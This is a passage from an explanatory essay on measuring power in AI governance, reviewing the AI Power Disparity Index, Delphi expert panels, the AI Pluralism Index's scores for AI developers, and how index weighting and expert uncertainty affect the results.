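Some indices use a geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. It limits how far a high score on one indicator can make up for a low score on another, but whether it shows an improvement can depend on the direction of the scales. Suppose a country's scores on two 100-point scales, where lower is better, go from 60 and 40 to 75 and 30. Their geometric mean falls from 49.0 to 47.4, which looks like an improvement. If the researcher reverses both scales so that higher is better, the scores go from 40 and 60 to 25 and 70, and their geometric mean falls from 49.0 to 41.8, which looks like a decline.

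Changing an index's weights does not always change its overall results. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) uses a Composite Power Index to compare countries' misinformation laws. The index gives imprisonment five points, fines three, content removal two, and coverage and correction one each. Giving every power one point instead produced the same overall regional pattern.

*V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that rates countries' political systems. Its index of electoral democracy correlates at 0.94 to 0.99 with versions that use other formulas, because most of its variables are strongly correlated. For example, countries with fraudulent elections also tend to censor the press. But there is no obvious reason for chip ownership and welfare appeals to be correlated, so an index of AI power is likely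 to be much more sensitive to its weights.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a composite index that would track power between groups of people involved in AI, starting with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. Following Dahl, the paper treats power as a relationship between two actors, A and B, and describes it along several dimensions. The table applies this scheme to the fictional vendor's power over the welfare agency, an example of the technology sector's power over government.

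| Dimension | What it covers | The vendor's power over the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | A's resources | The scoring model, its logs and the only engineers who understand it |
| Means | How A can use them | Recommending a threshold, raising the price or ending the contract |
| Scope | Which of B's actions A can affect | How many claims the agency refuses, but not the law on eligibility |
| Degree | How much A changes the probability of each action | The agency adopts a stricter threshold with probability 0.8 if the vendor recommends it and 0.3 otherwise, a difference of 0.5 |
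| Cost to A | What it costs A to influence B | Almost nothing for a recommendation, a tenth of its revenue if it ends the contract |
| Cost to B | What A's influence costs B | 14 months of delays if the agency refuses and has to replace the software |

Even without a total, the table shows that the vendor can easily influence the threshold but would seriously harm itself by carrying out its biggest threat.

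The last row needs a clearer definition, because Kim and colleagues describe the cost to B as the cost of complying in one place and the cost of refusing in another. A high cost of refusing strengthens A, but a high cost of complying gives B a reason to resist.

The agency's power over the vendor needs its own table, since the agency can cancel the contract or demand the logs. Four groups have 12 such one-way relationships, and with six dimensions for each relationship, that makes 72 entries. Kim and colleagues suggest that the finished index might split the technology sector into ten actors, which would bring the total to 13 actors and 936 entries. Many of those entries would need several indicators.

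Kim and colleagues tentatively conclude that the technology sector is gaining the most power. They cite cheaper hardware, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models. These are changes in resources, so they show little about whether companies now get their way more often. Widely available models may also give power to a company's customers or opponents.

The four groups are too broad to address either of the worries that motivate this kind of measurement. Civil society includes both a disabled applicant and a wealthy foundation, so the foundation's gains could hide the applicant's losses. If a president took power from parliament and the courts, all the gains and losses would fall within the government group. The definition covers only relations between human actors, so the index would also miss control that people lose to AI systems or that nobody gains.

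### Anonymous experts in several rounds

Kim and colleagues leave the choice of indicators to a Delphi process, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. They suggest starting with an open discussion of whether the index is feasible. The experts would then propose actors, indicators and data sources, and the organizers would report how much support each idea had. The rounds would continue until the answers stopped changing. Anonymity matters because a campaigner may hesitate to contradict a famous researcher from a company that funds the campaigner's field.

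Kim and colleagues do not appear to have published any scores since their paper came out in October 2025. The index is still a design, and the expert panel would have to settle most of the details.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what such a panel could produce. In this Delphi study, 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave power centralization an average severity of 3.47 out of 5. They estimated an 18 percent chance (95 percent range: 12 to 25 percent) that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were, and an 11 percent chance with pragmatic countermeasures.

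These numbers measure experts' concern about power, not power itself, and they cover several outcomes. The survey defined power centralization to include an unfair distribution of benefits. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as permanent authoritarian rule. Two experts could both answer 18 percent while imagining different events.

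The study also shows that a panel is likely to struggle to agree on ratings in the middle of the scale. Saeri and colleagues counted a consensus when 90 percent of the ratings fell within one point of the median. The experts reached consensus in 81 percent of cases where the median rating of an actor's vulnerability to a risk was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14 percent of cases where it was "moderately vulnerable". An early warning of lost control would have to come from the middle of the scale, where the experts agreed least.

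Who sits on the panel also matters. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) used a two-round Delphi of 29 European experts and cautions that few came from industry. A panel on power with few industry members might know little about how companies use their leverage. Kim and colleagues would first recruit through the organizers' contacts and then add people from groups that were missing.

### The AI Pluralism Index

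Unlike the power index, the AI Pluralism Index already has scores. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) uses it to rate AI developers on how much the people affected by their systems can shape those systems. The index has four equally weighted parts: participation in governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability.

The index counts only evidence that the public can inspect, and scores most indicators 0, 0.5 or 1. An advisory board scores 0 unless it has a charter, a list of members, regular meetings and published results. A consultation counts only if the company publishes how it responded. These rules exclude much empty publicity, but also real influence that leaves no public record.

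Mushkani calculates three scores to deal with missing evidence. One treats every unknown indicator as zero, one averages only the known indicators, and one gives every unknown indicator full marks. Coverage is the share of indicators with evidence.

In the pilot, which used evidence up to September 2025, OpenAI had the highest known-only score, 0.32 out of 1, with coverage of about 40 percent. Anthropic scored 0.20 with about 28 percent coverage. Stability AI, Mistral AI and Google DeepMind scored between 0.15 and 0.17, and Meta and Alibaba Cloud scored near 0.14. Median coverage was only about 18 percent. The version Mushkani published in 2026 reports the same results.

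The ranking of the top two companies is much less certain than it looks from their scores. Assuming coverage is the same in all four parts of the index, OpenAI would score about 0.13 if every unknown counted as zero and 0.73 if every unknown got full marks. Anthropic's range is about 0.06 to 0.78. The ranges overlap almost completely, so the pilot can't show which company gives outsiders more influence. Mushkani also describes checks on whether two people would score the same evidence alike and whether different weights would change the ranking, but reports no results from either.

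The index includes an indicator on the concentration of power. A company earns credit for binding rules, but not general promises. Such rules include neutral criteria for access to its models, guarantees that customers can export their data, and limits on exclusive partnerships. But this indicator is only one of five kinds of evidence in one of the index's four parts. If the five counted equally, it would make up 5 percent of the total, and a company could drop every such rule and more than recover the points by improving its documentation.

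Mushkani acknowledges that companies could publish documents without changing what they do. Even a real consultation can earn credit without shifting any control, because a reasoned rejection counts as a completed response. A company could receive 100 proposals from disability groups, reject each one with reasons, and still qualify. To detect this, a researcher would need to count how many proposals changed what the company would otherwise have decided.

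### A dashboard of AI's influence

A dashboard can collect indicators without combining them into one score. The website *Tracking AI Influence* does this for gradual disempowerment, showing key indicators of AI's growing influence on the economy, culture and society alongside recent news.

A count of AI use, such as the hours people spend with Claude Code, can rise without anyone losing control. A dashboard about disempowerment would therefore be more informative if it paired each count with an indicator of whether people can still change the result, such as the share of programmers who can fix a bug without AI.

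Trends are also hard to infer from news stories. If a site lists five alarming stories one month and ten the next, the increase may only reflect journalists' growing interest in the subject.

### Can anyone add up kinds of power?

The OECD handbook describes a long-running dispute between "aggregators" and "non-aggregators". Aggregators think a single figure can capture something real and is very useful for attracting the attention of journalists and politicians. Non-aggregators would stop at a good set of indicators, because they consider the weights used to combine them arbitrary.

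The case against combining indicators into a single score is especially strong for power. In the two-part example, the index's rise from 50 to 52.5 implies that a 15-point rise in the concentration of resources outweighs a 10-point fall in barriers to appeal. An applicant who can now get a wrongful refusal reversed may give more weight to the barriers, and someone who fears a coup may give more to the concentration of resources.

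Kim and colleagues accept much of this objection. They consider it futile to look for one absolute measure of an actor's power over everyone else, and they warn that the dimensions may not be comparable. They propose publishing a profile of each actor, separate figures for each relationship and a written report, so that readers could compare actors one dimension at a time, although the framework also allows for totals. They also do not want the index to reach zero, since governments should have more power than companies to make regulations.

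This answer works if readers look at the profiles, but a minister or a newspaper will probably quote the total, as happens with most rankings. International IDEA's *Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026) avoids the problem by offering no overall democracy score, even though its indices draw on 155 indicators for 174 countries. The AI Power Disparity Index could also drop its total, with little loss beyond some publicity.

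If the index's builders do want a total, they could publish a direction of change only when every set of weights the experts consider reasonable gives the same direction. In the example, if the experts' weights for resource concentration ranged from 30 to 50 percent, the builders would report only that concentration rose and barriers to appeal fell, without an overall direction.

Indicators can also be multiplied instead of added. V-Dem's electoral index is half a weighted average of five parts, such as clean elections and freedom of expression, and half the product of the same parts. If a country scores 0 on clean elections and a perfect 1 on everything else, the weighted average is 0.75 but the product is 0, so the index is 0.375. Coppedge and colleagues use both because some democratic rights can partly make up for one another, but the right to vote is worth little if the government rigs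 the count.

A similar formula could suit an index of contestability. A fair tribunal does nothing for people who never receive the refusal letter, so a high score for tribunal fairness should not fully offset a low score for notification. The argument is much weaker for combining chip ownership with appeals, because applicants can benefit from a good appeal system whoever owns the chips.

### Reporting how much experts disagree

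V-Dem also reports how uncertain its scores are, and a future index of AI power could do the same. Typically, five or more experts rate each indicator independently. Some are stricter than others, so V-Dem has experts rate the same hypothetical cases, and some of them also rate several countries. If one expert keeps giving a 2 where colleagues give a 3, the statistical model can adjust for the difference. It also gives more weight to experts whose ratings appear more reliable.

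V-Dem publishes a best estimate and a range for each score. The United States fell from 0.75 on the Liberal Democracy Index in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, with a 2025 range of 0.51 to 0.62. These are 68 percent ranges, so under V-Dem's model the true value has about a one in three chance of lying outside the range. The fall of 0.18 is still large compared with this range, but a difference of 0.03 between two countries with ranges this wide would mean very little.

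In the weighting example, the total rose from 50 to 52.5. If the experts' disagreement gave each total a range of 6 points either way, that rise would be too small to show a real change.

A narrow range shows that the experts agree, but they may all be wrong. Suppose each expert's score is typically off by 10 points. If their errors are independent, averaging five experts' scores reduces the typical error to about 4.5 points, and averaging 272 reduces it to about 0.6. But if all of them also underestimate some form of power by 5 points, averaging more scores won't remove that error. It will narrow the range around the wrong score, making that score look more reliable.

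Experts on AI could easily share such a blind spot. Many rely on the same published data, and many have worked for technology companies or received funding from them. A Delphi process may not help, because showing experts one another's answers corrects only the mistakes that someone in the group can recognize.

The organizers could check for shared errors by including real past cases, with the names removed, among the hypothetical ones. For example, they could describe Michigan's automated fraud findings as they looked in 2014, with few successful appeals and no audit, and ask how much control the claimants had. If nearly everyone on the panel said they had a lot of control, the panel's agreement about today's systems would deserve less trust.
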